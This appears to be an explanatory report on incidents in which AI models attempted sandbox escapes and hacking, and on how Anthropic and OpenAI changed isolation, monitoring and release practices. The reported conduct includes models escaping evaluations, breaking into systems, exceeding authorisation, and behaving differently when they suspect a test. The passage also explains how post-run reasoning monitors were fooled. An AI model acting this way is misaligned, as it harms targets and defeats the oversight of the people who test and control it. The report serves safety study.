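Both companies also ran these tests without the safeguards in their public products, because they wanted to measure what the models could do. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that its production safeguards would have detected the activity as unsafe. These are some of the changes the companies described:

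| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Check that the sandbox is sealed before every evaluation; have the model try to escape under close supervision | Stronger sandboxes; less internet access; continuous tests with simulated attacks |
| Monitoring | Software that blocks an escape attempt before it runs and alerts a person | Monitoring of the model's written reasoning in all tool-using evaluations of its most capable models |
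| Tasks | Confirm that each task has a solution; tell the model what it must not touch | Reward models for stopping or asking when a task is broken or impossible |
| Stopping | End any run that goes outside its limits | Pause after the most severe alerts unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false |

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused its security tests while it put the first measures in place, and asked outside testers who use its unreleased models without the usual safeguards to follow the same practices. Blocking an action before it runs protects much better than alerting someone, because an agent can do a great deal in 30 minutes. OpenAI intends to eventually shut down severe cases automatically.

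### Does a model behave in tests as it does in use?

Even a sealed sandbox can give misleading results if the model behaves differently there than in deployment. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that training models not to break rules secretly had reduced this behaviour in OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4% in their tests. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and experiments showed that this awareness itself made secret rule-breaking less common. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model doesn't suspect a test.

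Anthropic's incidents suggest that the opposite error can also occur, where a model that thinks nothing around it is real does things it would refuse to do to a real company. To study this, Anthropic recreated one of the exercises as a simulation. Claude Mythos 5, the model from the most worrying incident, took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Because they were right, the 30% could overstate how often they would harm real targets.

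Mythos 5's belief that the systems were not real seems to have been partly an excuse. Anthropic restarted the recorded run from various points and added clues that the systems were real. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. An internal research model had stopped by itself in the original incident, but this may have been luck, because it usually continued its attack when Anthropic restarted that run.

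Although the rates in the simulation were high, Anthropic found only six such runs among the 141,006 it first reviewed. A behaviour can be common under particular conditions but rare overall because those conditions are rare. Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was simulated or real. The company has since added one.

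A model's behavior also depends on the software around it. OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model tries to compromise the systems it runs on. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. A test of the bare model can therefore greatly overstate the product's danger, but it is still the right test for finding out what would happen if the safeguards failed.

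Monitors may make the same mistake as the model. Anthropic found that one type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Monitors that block actions during the run caught such behaviour reliably. OpenAI found that its monitors of written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face, though it had improved these monitors using lessons from the incident.

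Previews with live requests can make it harder for an agent to recognize that it is being tested, because real customers' messages don't look like test questions. The agent may still notice that its changes are being held back, but letting it write to a realistic copy of the system avoids that clue.

### The Astra releases

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was its first at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. This classification restricted the model's release but did not stop it. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected organisations, with wider access to follow. The public version refuses advanced requests about hacking, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities.

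OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, but Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the company had shelved the release. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

Restricting access makes sense when the main danger is a user who asks for help with an attack. It is much less useful against a model that exceeds its instructions, because the model may do so for a trustworthy user too. Outsiders can't tell from the reports how often GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its instructions or what rate OpenAI would have accepted, so they can't judge whether the standard for release was appropriate. But the decision kept a model with a known fault from the public, at considerable commercial cost to OpenAI.
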